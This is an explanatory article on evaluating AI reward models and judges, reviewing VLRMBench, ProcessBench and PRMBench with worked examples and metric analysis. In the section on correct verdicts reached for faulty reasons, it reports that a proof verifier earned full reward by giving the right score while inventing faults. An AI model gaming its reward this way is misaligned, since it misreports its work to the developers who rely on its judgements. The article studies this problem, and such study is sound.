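# How to evaluate reward models across process judgement, outcome judgement and critique generation

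## What reward models judge, and why one score may not cover it

A reward model is an AI model that judges another's output. Its judgement may be a number, a verdict such as "the first answer is better", or a written assessment. Researchers call the model it judges the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model more narrowly, as a function that takes a problem, a response and sometimes extra context, such as a reference answer, and returns a number.

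Developers need reward models because they often cannot write a rule that captures what they want. A short program can check whether a sum comes to 66, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Liu and colleagues point out that even where a checker exists, it needs a known right answer and usually grades only the end of a solution, not the steps leading to it.

### Where developers use them

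The best-known use is training from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict those picks, then has it score fresh answers from the policy, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

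$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so the score of a single answer means little on its own.

Other uses leave the policy unchanged. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a question and the system keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. The usual alternative is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer and fails when the policy is wrong more often than right. In step-by-step search, the policy proposes several next steps at each point, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from those with high scores.

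A reward model can also guide revision. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores every step of a solution, then has the policy rewrite the solution from the lowest-scoring step onward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback for mathematical proofs. A verifier lists the faults in a proof, and the proof writer tries again using that list.

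These uses require different skills. Best-of-N only requires the reward model to rank the right answer first. Search requires it to score unfinished work sensibly, and revision requires it to locate the fault and, ideally, describe it. A single low score on a finished answer does little to help a model repair it.

### Three roles, and two kinds of model

Outcome judgement means judging a finished answer as a whole, alone or against other answers. Process judgement means judging the individual steps in a solution or in an AI agent's work on a task. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an output and why, sometimes with a correction. VLRMBench, a benchmark for reward models that handle images and text, tests all three.

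Discriminative reward models output only scores, so they can judge outcomes or steps but cannot write critiques. Engineers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that produces a score. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning first. A program then extracts the verdict from the text, or from the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes". Researchers often call a generative model used this way a judge, whether they trained it for the job or prompted a general-purpose model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also describes a hybrid, with one output layer for the score and another for the critique.

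Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail score-only ones on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues find that in some reasoning tasks, generative models typically beat score-only models built on the same base model, especially in best-of-N and search, though they take longer to run. These findings may not conflict, since Lambert is writing about general benchmarks and Liu and colleagues about reasoning.

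The commonest measure of outcome judgement is pairwise accuracy: the share of answer pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer with the better label. For $M$ pairs, where $y_i^{+}$ is the better answer to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the worse,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{R(x_i, y_i^{+}) > R(x_i, y_i^{-})\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the reward model $R$ scores the better answer higher and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. For a judge that picks a winner without giving scores, accuracy is how often it picks the better answer.

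The formula ignores the size of each win and treats every comparison separately, which matters when a reward model has to choose among many answers. Suppose a model has 90% pairwise accuracy and only one of eight sampled answers to a question is right. To pick the right answer, the model must score it above the other seven. If the seven comparisons were independent, this would happen with probability $0.9^7$, or about 48%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a high pairwise score does not guarantee a good pick. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that pairwise accuracy alone may not reflect how useful a reward model is in practice.

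### One solution, judged three ways

A shirt costs 80. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. What does the buyer pay? Suppose a policy answers like this:

1. 25% of 80 is 30.
2. 80 minus 30 is 60.
3. 10% of 60 is 6, and 60 plus 6 is 66.

The final answer is correct even though the first two steps are wrong. The discount is 20, not 30, and 80 minus 30 is 50, not 60. The two errors cancel, leaving the correct price of 60, or 66 after tax.

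An outcome judgement based on the final answer marks a solution correct even when wrong reasoning led to the right answer. Most automatic grading of mathematics works this way, and its users know the weakness. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential comparison of outcome and process training, describes such solutions as misgraded.

A correct process judgement marks steps 1 and 2 wrong. Step 3 is harder to judge because its arithmetic is sound and its conclusion true, but it starts from an unjustified number. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with expert labels, consider the correctness of any step after the first error debatable. They therefore use a first-error test, in which the model must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Here the right answer is step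 1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels the solution up to each step, rather than the step alone, so every label after an error reflects that error.

A correct critique would read something like: "25% of 80 is 20, not 30. The subtraction is also wrong, since 80 minus 30 is 50. The errors cancel, so the total of 66 is right, but the working does not support it."

A judge might solve the problem itself, get 66, see that the solution also ends in 66, and approve it. This judge passes the outcome test but fails the other two, because it reports no wrong step and praises the clear working. Another judge might flag step 1, conclude that the total must therefore be wrong, and explain that the tax should have come before the discount. It passes the first-error test but fails the other two, because the total is right and the order of discount and tax doesn't affect it. A judge that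 writes the right critique but gets the verdict wrong seems to be rare. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers and reports that a wrong verdict almost always comes with a flawed critique, while right verdicts often come with invalid ones.

Process and outcome judgement can even rank two solutions in opposite order. Suppose a second policy also starts with a discount of 30, but then subtracts correctly to get 50, adds 5 and answers 55. It makes one mistake and the first policy makes two, so counting sound steps favours the second policy, while checking the final answer favours the first.

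Language models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions from twelve open-weight models and found wrong steps in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the sample. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flaws in 20% to 40% of three models' right answers, though they relied on another language model to detect them. When they trained a model by rewarding only right answers, its accuracy rose but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

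A judge can also give a correct verdict for faulty reasons. Shao and colleagues first trained their proof verifier by rewarding it for matching experts' scores. It could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. After they added a second model to check whether the faults were real, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the accuracy of its scores did not change. The size of the gain is uncertain because the checking model also supplied the quality ratings, but score accuracy alone would have shown no improvement. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a judge only on whether it picked the right winner raised its verdict accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%, while the accuracy of its judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

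### "Is this step correct?" and "Will a correct answer follow?"

In process judgement, a step's score can mean either that the step is true and follows from the earlier ones, or that the policy is likely to reach the right answer from there. Reinforcement learning calls this likelihood a value, and on the shirt problem it differs from the correctness of the step.

| Step | Is it correct? | Will a correct answer follow? |
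|---|---|---|
| 25% of 80 is 30 | No | Unlikely: careful work from here gives 55 |
| 80 minus 30 is 60 | No | Very likely: only the tax remains |
| 60 plus 6 is 66 | Debatable | Yes: the answer is already there |

The confusion arises partly because labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers estimate labels by sampling. They have a model complete the solution $K$ times from a given step and count the completions, $c$, that reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual labels, a soft label equal to $c/K$ and a hard label that is 1 if $c$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Under the hard rule, the false first step about the shirt counts as correct if even one completion corrects the mistake or repeats the subtraction that happened to give the right answer.

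Such labels measure the wrong thing if the aim is to find errors. *SCAN* (2025) argues that a reward model trained on them learns the chance that the completing model will succeed, which depends on how good that model is. That chance can be low after a correct step if the completing model is weak, or high after a wrong step if it is strong enough to recover. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success, so the name doesn't tell a reader which kind is meant.

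The difference shows up in test results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on sampled labels, on labels from a language model and on human labels, then tested each in two ways. The best-of-8 column gives the average share of problems on which the chosen answer was right. The first-error score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones.

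| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 | First-error score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two columns rank the three models in opposite orders, so choosing by best-of-8 alone would select the model that was worst at finding errors. The best-of-8 differences mean little, because the scores span only one point and plain majority voting, at 66.2%, beats all three models. The 16-point gap in the error-finding column is hard to dismiss, especially since the model trained on human labels had less than a third as much training data.

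To rank whole solutions, a developer has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number, and the right method depends on the kind of score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of this kind gives the steps of the shirt solution 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The product is about 0.002, so the solution ranks low. A value model might give the same steps 0.2, 0.95 and 0.99. Its last score already takes the earlier steps into account, so the natural summary is 0.99, and the solution ranks high. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in practice. The last score worked best for models trained on sampled labels, and the product or the minimum worked best for the others.

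Both questions are worth asking. A value estimate is useful when the only goal of a search is to reach the right answer. Finding a mistake to revise, or training a model to produce sound working, requires knowing whether the step is correct.

### Why the first benchmarks used pairs

In early tests of reward models, researchers working on mathematics mostly used best-of-N, as Lightman and colleagues did. Those working on chat models held back some human preference pairs from training and counted how many the reward model got right. But people disagree about which answer is better, and according to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), that disagreement capped accuracy on the older preference sets at 60% to 70%. The paper introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. It also uses pairs of answers, but the two differ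 for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug or a false fact.

Preference pairs matched the form of the training data. They needed no policy to generate answers and no reinforcement learning run, so a test took little compute, and Lambert and colleagues could run theirs on more than 80 models. Pairs also make it possible to compare models whose outputs differ. Two reward models may produce numbers in quite different ranges, and a prompted judge may produce none, but each can be tested on which of two answers it ranks higher. However, a pair contains no labels for individual steps and no reference account of why the worse answer is worse.

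## One question set for all three roles: VLRMBench

Most tests of reward models that read images also used pairs of answers. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) has 1,250 questions, each asking which of two answers is better. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) thought this too narrow. Their benchmark, *VLRMBench*, combines process judgement, outcome judgement and critique writing in 12 tasks with 12,634 questions in total. They tested 26 models on it.

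All 12 VLRMBench tasks come from the same 1,000 solved problems, which makes the benchmark unusually good for comparing roles. If a model does well in one role and badly in another, differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain the gap.

Ruan and colleagues prompted 26 general-purpose models to act as judges, none of which had special training for judging. Reward models that output only a score could not be included, since most tasks require a written reply.

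### Building the question set

Ruan and colleagues began with 16,550 questions and 19,343 images from eight existing datasets. Four cover mathematics with diagrams or charts. Two cover hallucination, where a model reports things that are not in the image, and two require combining information from several images.

A small open-weight model, Qwen2VL-7B, then answered every question twice, once without the image and once with it. Ruan and colleagues kept only the 6,715 questions that the model got wrong both times. This removed questions that it could answer without the image and questions that were too easy with it.

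To get sound solutions, Ruan and colleagues had QVQ-72B-preview, a larger open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, solve the remaining questions. They discarded every solution whose final answer did not match the dataset's, and OpenAI's GPT-4o divided the rest into steps. They had 3,335 solutions after this stage. They then dropped those with fewer than five steps or more than 20 and chose among the three subject areas. Three PhD volunteers read the chosen solutions, and if one found a mistake, all three corrected it together. The final set has 1,000 solutions.

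Ruan and colleagues aimed for a balance between the subject areas but fell far short, with 547 solutions on mathematics, 396 on hallucination and only 57 on multiple images. The volunteers who reviewed the solutions also missed at least one error. It appears in a solution, printed in the supplement, about whether Mark Zuckerberg was richer than Larry Ellison in March 2020. The volunteers corrected Ellison's wealth from 50.9 to 59.0 billion dollars and changed the final answer from yes to no, but they left step 7, which still concludes that Zuckerberg was richer. A judge that correctly flags step 7 will be marked wrong unless a later edit happened to change that step. The printed samples are too few to estimate how often the reviewers missed such errors.

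### Eight tasks on steps

For the step tasks, GPT-4o altered at least one step, but never all, in each sound solution and recorded which steps it had changed. The judge sees the image, the question and the altered solution, and must return a list with a 1 for each faulty step and a 0 for each other step.

| Task | Questions | What the altered steps contain |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 998 | Errors meant to make the final answer wrong |
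| Redundancy detection | 997 | Padding or repetition that leaves the reasoning correct |
| Confidence misdirection | 994 | The step-correctness errors, reworded with terms such as "definitely" |
| Existential hallucination | 946 | Objects that are not in the image, or neglect of objects that are |
| Attribute hallucination | 944 | A wrong size, colour or shape |
| Detail error | 659 | A wrong number or symbol |
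| Spatial relationship | 126 | A wrong position, such as "below" for "above" |
| Image confusion | 58 | Content of one image attributed to another |

In one example from the supplement, purple is the largest slice of a pie chart, at 32%. GPT-4o changed purple to 26%, which made blue the largest at 28%, and carried the change through six of the nine steps. Step 5 of the altered solution adds the slices to 94% but describes the total as perfect, an error a judge can catch without looking at the chart.

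Another altered solution, classed as attribute hallucination, changes $(9-7)^2$ to $(9-6)^2$ but leaves the result at 4. This is an arithmetic error rather than a misread colour or shape, so the task names are only a rough guide to the skill each task measures.

VLRMBench cannot measure how often a judge reports errors in an error-free solution, because every altered solution contains at least one faulty step. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt also states that there is an error to find. The first-error test by Zheng and colleagues does include error-free solutions.

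#### Weighted F1

Most steps in most solutions are sound, so plain accuracy would flatter a judge that never objects. Ruan and colleagues use a weighted F1 score instead. F1 combines two quantities for a class of steps, say the wrong ones. Precision is the share of the steps the judge called wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong steps that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. With $N$ steps in the solution, the benchmark's score is

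$$F1_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N}\,F1_{\text{sound}} + \frac{N_{\text{sound}}}{N}\,F1_{\text{wrong}}$$

VLRMBench weights the F1 for sound steps by the share of wrong steps, and the F1 for wrong steps by the share of sound steps, so the rarer class counts for more.

Take a solution of ten steps, two of them wrong, and a judge that calls all ten correct. Its accuracy is 80%. For the sound steps its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 1, so

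$$F1_{\text{sound}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.89$$

F1 for the wrong steps is 0 because the judge found none. The weighted score is $0.2 \times 0.89 + 0.8 \times 0 \approx 0.18$. The more common weighted F1, which multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the steps, would give the same judge 0.71.

A judge that marks one of the two wrong steps as wrong, and no correct steps, scores 0.72. A judge that marks all ten steps as wrong scores 0.27, which is poor but higher than the score for marking none.

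The score has a drawback when someone compares tasks. If a fraction $q$ of the steps is wrong, a judge that flags nothing gets

$$\frac{2q(1-q)}{2-q}$$

That comes to 0.33 on the pie chart solution, where six of the nine steps are wrong, and 0.08 on the supplement's spatial example, where one of the twelve is wrong. Answering without judging the steps therefore scores four times as high on one example as on the other, so a gap between two tasks may partly reflect how many steps GPT-4o altered.

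Faulty labels also lower scores. In the printed example of existential hallucination, which concerns a bar chart, steps 2, 5 and 8 are labelled as altered, but step 2 is word for word the same as in the original. Alibaba's Qwen2.5VL-72B flagged only steps 5 and 8, where the solution mentions a bar that does not exist. That looks like the correct answer, but the formula gives it 0.84 instead of 1.

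### Two tasks on outcomes

In "Multi-solution Judgment" (2,986 questions), the judge scores an original solution and an altered version of it, each from 0 to 10. Ruan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and add up each solution's scores. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the original gets the higher total.

The altered versions come from the tasks on step correctness, redundancy and confident wording, so in about a third of the pairs both solutions are correct and one is just wordier. The criteria in the prompt are how well-reasoned and accurate each solution is and whether it addresses the question. They don't include brevity, so a judge could reasonably give such a pair equal scores.

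Equal scores count as wrong, however, so a judge that cannot tell the solutions apart can score well below 50%. A judge that gave every solution an 8 would get 0%. One that drew each score at random from 8, 9 and 10 would prefer the original in one third of single comparisons, and in 38% once the scores from both orders are added together. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless take 50% as the chance level. Eighteen of the 26 models score below 50% on this task, more likely because they gave many pairs the same score than because they judge worse than a coin toss.

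"Forecasting Future" (2,416 questions) shows the judge only the first few steps of a solution and asks whether they will lead to a correct final answer. The judge replies Yes or No and is again scored on accuracy. Ruan and colleagues want such forecasts because a system that samples many solutions could save computing time by abandoning unpromising ones early.

Ruan and colleagues classify this task as an outcome task, but the judge never sees an outcome. It has to estimate value, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from judging whether a step is correct. Ruan and colleagues describe no sampling of continuations, so the label apparently reflects how one particular solution ended. They do not report how often the right answer is Yes, so the chance level of this task is also unknown.

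Even the two-solution task differs from judging final answers. In the supplement's example, the problem asks for an angle of a triangle inside a circle, and the answer is 50 degrees. The altered solution misstates a theorem in step 2 and calculates 180 − 90 − 40 as 70 in step 5, but then goes back to 50 for its final answer. A program that checks only final answers would rate the two solutions equally, so a judge has to read the steps to prefer the original.

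### Two tasks on critiques

In "Error Reason Analysis" (974 questions), the judge receives a flawed solution, is told that it contains errors, and must explain each one. In "Error Correction" (536 questions), the judge must provide only a corrected solution, without an explanation. GPT-4o's replies to both tasks serve as the baseline. Another model compares each judge's reply with GPT-4o's and scores both from 0 to 10. The results are reported as shares of wins, ties and losses against GPT-4o.

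Ruan and colleagues don't name the model that made these comparisons, either in the paper or beside the prompts in the supplement. The omission matters because, if the model was GPT-4o, it was judging its own output against that of other models.

The judge, whichever model it was, had little information to work with. For explanations, the prompt contains the image, the question, the flawed solution and the two replies, but not GPT-4o's record of which steps it had altered. The judge could therefore prefer a fluent explanation of an error that doesn't exist. For corrections, the prompt also omits the flawed solution. This makes it almost the same as the prompt for the two-solution task, so a model that tends to overlook wrong steps would overlook them here too.

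The critiques in the supplement show why this is a real worry. Qwen2.5VL-72B lists four errors in a solution about the average of three medians, but its critique describes two of them as not leading to any error. Ruan and colleagues also appear to have paired the critiques with the wrong version of the solution. The flawed solution as printed divides 13 by 3 and gets 4, but critiques from several models, including GPT-4o, object to a median of 7 and a final answer of 5. Neither mistake appears in the printed solution, though the two numbers are consistent with each other, since $(6+7+2)/3 = 5$. The mismatch may only be a slip in preparing the supplement, but it prevents readers from using the example to check which critique was best.

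### The leader changes with the role

The table gives results for five of the 26 models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5VL-72B, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet and InternVL2.5-8B, a small open-weight model. The averages weight each task by its number of questions. For the critique tasks, the table gives the percentages of wins and losses against GPT-4o, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

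| Model | Steps, average F1 | Outcomes, average | Two solutions, accuracy | Forecasting, accuracy | Explaining errors, win / loss | Correcting errors, win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | **63.4** | 64.4 | 54.2 | 77.1 | 32.8 / 44.7 | 7.1 / 40.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 62.9 | **79.0** | **82.2** | 75.1 | 60.6 / 13.9 | **21.2** / 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 62.6 | 72.1 | 65.6 | **80.2** | **74.1** / 10.8 | 15.6 / 7.3 |
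| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 66.3 | 58.4 | 76.0 | baseline | baseline |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.6 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 73.8 | 34.5 / 43.6 | 6.2 / 57.7 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash scores highest on judging steps, Claude-3.5-Sonnet on judging outcomes and correcting errors, and Qwen2.5VL-72B on explaining errors. Choosing a judge by step score alone would therefore select Gemini-2.0-Flash, which loses to GPT-4o more often than it wins at explaining errors. Some of these leads are more reliable than others.

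On the step tasks, the top five models average within one point of each other, and their order depends on which tasks are included. For instance, Qwen2.5VL-72B scores 41.7 on redundancy detection, which is more about style than correctness, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet scores 53.7. On the other seven tasks, Qwen2.5VL-72B averages about 67, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o average about 65.

GPT-4o's ranking may also be inflated, because it wrote the errors that the models had to find and may have recognised them more easily. Any advantage was small, though. It comes first on the basic step-correctness task, with 73.7, but only 0.9 points ahead of Qwen2.5VL-72B, and it is last of the top five over all eight tasks. Errors planted by a model may also differ from those that models make unprompted, which affects every model tested.

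Claude-3.5-Sonnet leads on outcomes only because of the two-solution task; it comes eighth at forecasting. Its 82.2% on pairs is far ahead of the other models, but the way Ruan and colleagues built the pairs leaves some doubt about what it did better. Even if it had been right on every pair with a real error, it would have reached only about 67%. To get to 82%, it must also have preferred the shorter solution in nearly half of the pairs that differ only in padding. A judge that caught most of the errors but did not penalise wordiness could have scored GPT-4o's 58%. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect a difference in preference for shorter solutions, but we can't tell how much because the published table gives one figure for all the pairs.

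The results for InternVL2.5-8B are the most striking sign that a model can do well in one role and badly in another. It ranks third of 26 on outcomes, just ahead of GPT-4o, but 23rd on steps, with less than half of GPT-4o's score. A developer who tested it only on pairs would have concluded that this small model matches GPT-4o. The versions with 38 and 78 billion parameters score about twice as high on steps but do worse on pairs, at 45.1% and 48.6%, perhaps just because they gave tied scores more often. Ties can't explain the 8B model's forecasting score of 73.8%, since those answers are Yes or No, but that score is hard to interpret because the share of Yes answers is unknown.

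Ties could also explain another result. The accuracy of Qwen2.5VL-3B, one of the smallest models, rose by 12.4 points when it judged each pair several times and Ruan and colleagues combined its verdicts by voting. They take this as evidence that more computing time improves judgement. It may, but repeated sampling also breaks ties, which can raise accuracy under this scoring rule and never lowers it.

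On explaining errors, Qwen2.5VL-72B's 74.1% is well clear of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's 60.6%. A different comparing model would probably not reverse a gap of that size.

 Without a reference account of the errors, though, it is unclear how much of the gap reflects accuracy and how much presentation.

Claude-3.5-Sonnet has the most wins against GPT-4o on correcting errors, 21.2%, but it loses 24.9% of the comparisons, so GPT-4o beats it more often than not when the two differ. Qwen2.5VL-72B wins 15.6% and loses only 7.3%. If a tie counts as half a win, Claude-3.5-Sonnet gets 48% and Qwen2.5VL-72B gets 54%. Which model is better depends on whether the developer wants occasional excellent corrections or few failures. Ruan and colleagues also fed critiques back to the answering model, which tests their usefulness more directly than win rates do.

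Using *ViLBench*, another benchmark for models that read images, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that neither outcome nor process judgement was better on every task, and that stronger models were not always better judges.

### What misled the judges

Ruan and colleagues group the open-weight models by size: under 10 billion parameters, 10 to 40 billion, and over 40 billion. The average scores on the step tasks show which kinds of fault the judges tended to miss.

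| Task | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 37.4 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Confidence misdirection | 30.6 | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| Detail error | 35.6 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Existential hallucination | 22.8 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Attribute hallucination | 23.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Image confusion | 28.4 | 37.8 | 38.0 |
| Spatial relationship | 20.4 | 26.0 | 23.4 |

Small models scored 6.8 points lower when errors were worded confidently than when the same errors were worded plainly. Ruan and colleagues write that the loss remains significant in larger models, but the large group lost only 0.9 points. Claude-3.5-Sonnet lost 5.1, so larger models aren't always more resistant to confident wording. The test may also understate the problem, because GPT-4o added confident words only to wrong steps. A judge could therefore have scored well by treating words like "undoubtedly" as a sign of error.

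The large models had more trouble with invented image content. They scored 9 points lower on invented or missing objects than on ordinary errors, and 14 points lower on wrong attributes. The scoring formula could explain some of that gap, because it gives a judge that does no real checking a lower score when few steps are wrong. But in the supplement's examples, the detail error and the attribute hallucination each affect one step in eight, and the large models did almost as well on detail errors as on step correctness. So the difficulty probably lies in comparing the text with the image. *VL-RewardBench* supports this reading, since its judges erred on more than 67% of the perception questions and 41.8% of the reasoning questions.

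Scores were lowest on spatial relations in every size group, and GPT-4o scored only 48.2 on this task. It has 126 questions, and image confusion has 58, so each image confusion question is worth 1.7 points. Together the two tasks make up 3% of the step questions. A judge could fail both completely with little effect on its average, which matters to anyone who wants a reward model for maps, floor plans or robot cameras.

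Ruan and colleagues tested four models on solutions of different lengths, and all four did worse on longer ones. GPT-4o's step-correctness score fell from 77.8 on solutions of up to ten steps to 68.6 on those of more than 15, and InternVL2.5-78B's fell from 68.2 to 54.1. The benchmark excludes solutions of more than 20 steps, so it doesn't measure how models do on the much longer solutions that reasoning models now write.

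The order of the two solutions also affected the results. Llama3.2-11B picked the better solution in 52.8% of pairs when it came first and in 8.4% when it came second. GPT-4o's rate fell from 52.2% to 43.1%, while InternVL2.5-78B's rose from 38.6% to 45.6%. Adding up the scores from both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but using only one order leaves that bias in the result.

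Some low scores come mostly from trouble with the form of the reply, not from poor judgement. On the pie chart solution, which has nine steps, Llama3.2-11B returned a list of four numbers and Qwen2.5VL-3B wrote dozens of zeros. Showing Llama3.2-11B one worked example raised its step-correctness score from 33.9 to 42.2, but the same help lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.0 points and InternVL2.5-78B's by 6.2.

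QVQ-72B-preview had written the original solutions, so it had already reached the accepted answer to these questions. As a judge it scored 34.3 on steps, and 38.4% on forecasting, the lowest of all 26 models. According to the supplement, this was because it often ignored the instructions and solved the problem again, giving an answer such as "B" when the prompt asked for a list of zeros and ones. Ruan and colleagues put this down to poor instruction-following. It does not seem to be a general fault of models that reason at length, because the thinking version of Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.1 on steps. The result does show that a model can solve a problem and still be useless at judging a solution to it.

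Model family seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The average step score rises from 29.8 in the small group to 45.9 in the middle group, but only to 46.1 in the large group. Ruan and colleagues recommend that developers start with middle-sized models when they train a reward model. Scores in the large group vary widely, however, with Qwen2.5VL-72B at 62.6 and Llama3.2-90B at 36.2. Within the Qwen2.5VL family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters nearly doubled the score, from 33.4 to 62.6.

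### Scores for newer models

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Apparently no VLRMBench scores have been published for later models. The existing scores therefore don't show how well current models judge, and some of the weaknesses may be gone. The differences between roles are the more lasting result, though nobody has yet used VLRMBench to check whether they persist in stronger models.

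Anyone who runs VLRMBench may find it easiest to leave out the critique tasks. In October 2025, *Add VLRMBench Support* (Winston-Yuan, 2025) proposed code for running the benchmark in VLMEvalKit, a shared toolkit for testing models that read images. The code scores the eight step tasks and the two-solution task but not the critique tasks, because those need an additional model to compare the replies.

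## Tests built on solutions with labelled steps

VLRMBench tests process judgement with errors that GPT-4o inserted into correct solutions. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., December 2024) instead uses solutions that models got wrong on their own, in which people then found the mistakes. Most later work on process judgement reports a ProcessBench score.

### The first-error test

The problems in ProcessBench come from the test sets of four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school level), MATH (competition level), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad level). Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some split their work into many tiny paragraphs and others wrote long blocks, so Zheng and colleagues had a Qwen model redo the paragraph breaks to make each paragraph roughly one complete step. They then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

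The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam before labelling. They could see a reference solution because they hesitated over the harder problems without one. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed on the same step. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but probably also makes errors look easier to locate than they are. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators all agreed only 47.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for sound grade-school solutions.

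The finished set has 3,400 solutions, 2,221 with an error and 1,179 without. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. Naming the step just before or after the first error counts as a miss.

Zheng and colleagues score flawed and sound solutions separately. If $a_f$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and $a_s$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is their harmonic mean:

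$$F1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s}$$

A judge that never reports an error has $a_s = 1$ and $a_f = 0$, so it scores 0. Plain accuracy would give it 35%, the share of sound solutions in the set. A judge that reports an error in every solution also scores 0, because it passes no sound solution.

Some real judges come close to these extremes. On the OlympiadBench part, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 99.1% of the sound solutions but located only 2.1% of the errors, for an F1 of 4.1. Llama-3.1-8B located 32.4% of the errors but passed only 1.5% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 2.8. The ordinary average of Qwen's two percentages would be about 51.

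This F1 differs from the weighted F1 in VLRMBench, which combines precision and recall over individual steps, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable. The headline ProcessBench score is the unweighted average of the scores on its four parts. GSM8K has 400 solutions and the other parts have 1,000 each, so each GSM8K solution counts 2.5 times as much as a solution from any other part.

### Planted errors and natural errors

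Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, went back to planting errors, but sorted them by kind. They started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, and asked GPT-4o to introduce a particular flaw into each. There are eight kinds:

- a redundant step
- circular reasoning
- a false statement
- a contradiction between steps
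- a rule borrowed from a domain where it does not apply
- a false statement made with great confidence
- a missing condition
- a subtly altered statement that still looks right

A ninth category tests for false alarms with 165 correct alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 cases, which average 13.4 steps, and the judge has to label every step.

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found that just over 92% of the edits were correct and reasonable. If the rest are similar, several hundred cases have doubtful labels. The main score is a weighted sum of F1 for sound steps and F1 for flawed steps. Random labelling scores 50. Song and colleagues chose the weights to spread the models' scores as far apart as possible, so the gap between two scores is only a rough measure of how much the models differ.

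Planted errors help show which kinds of error a judge overlooks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a score-only model from Alibaba, scored 78.6 on confident false statements but 50.4 on redundancy, about the same as guessing. A reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 scored 71.8 and 68.5, respectively. ProcessBench could not have revealed this gap, because its annotators did not record the kind of error they found, and it does not necessarily count a redundant step as an error.

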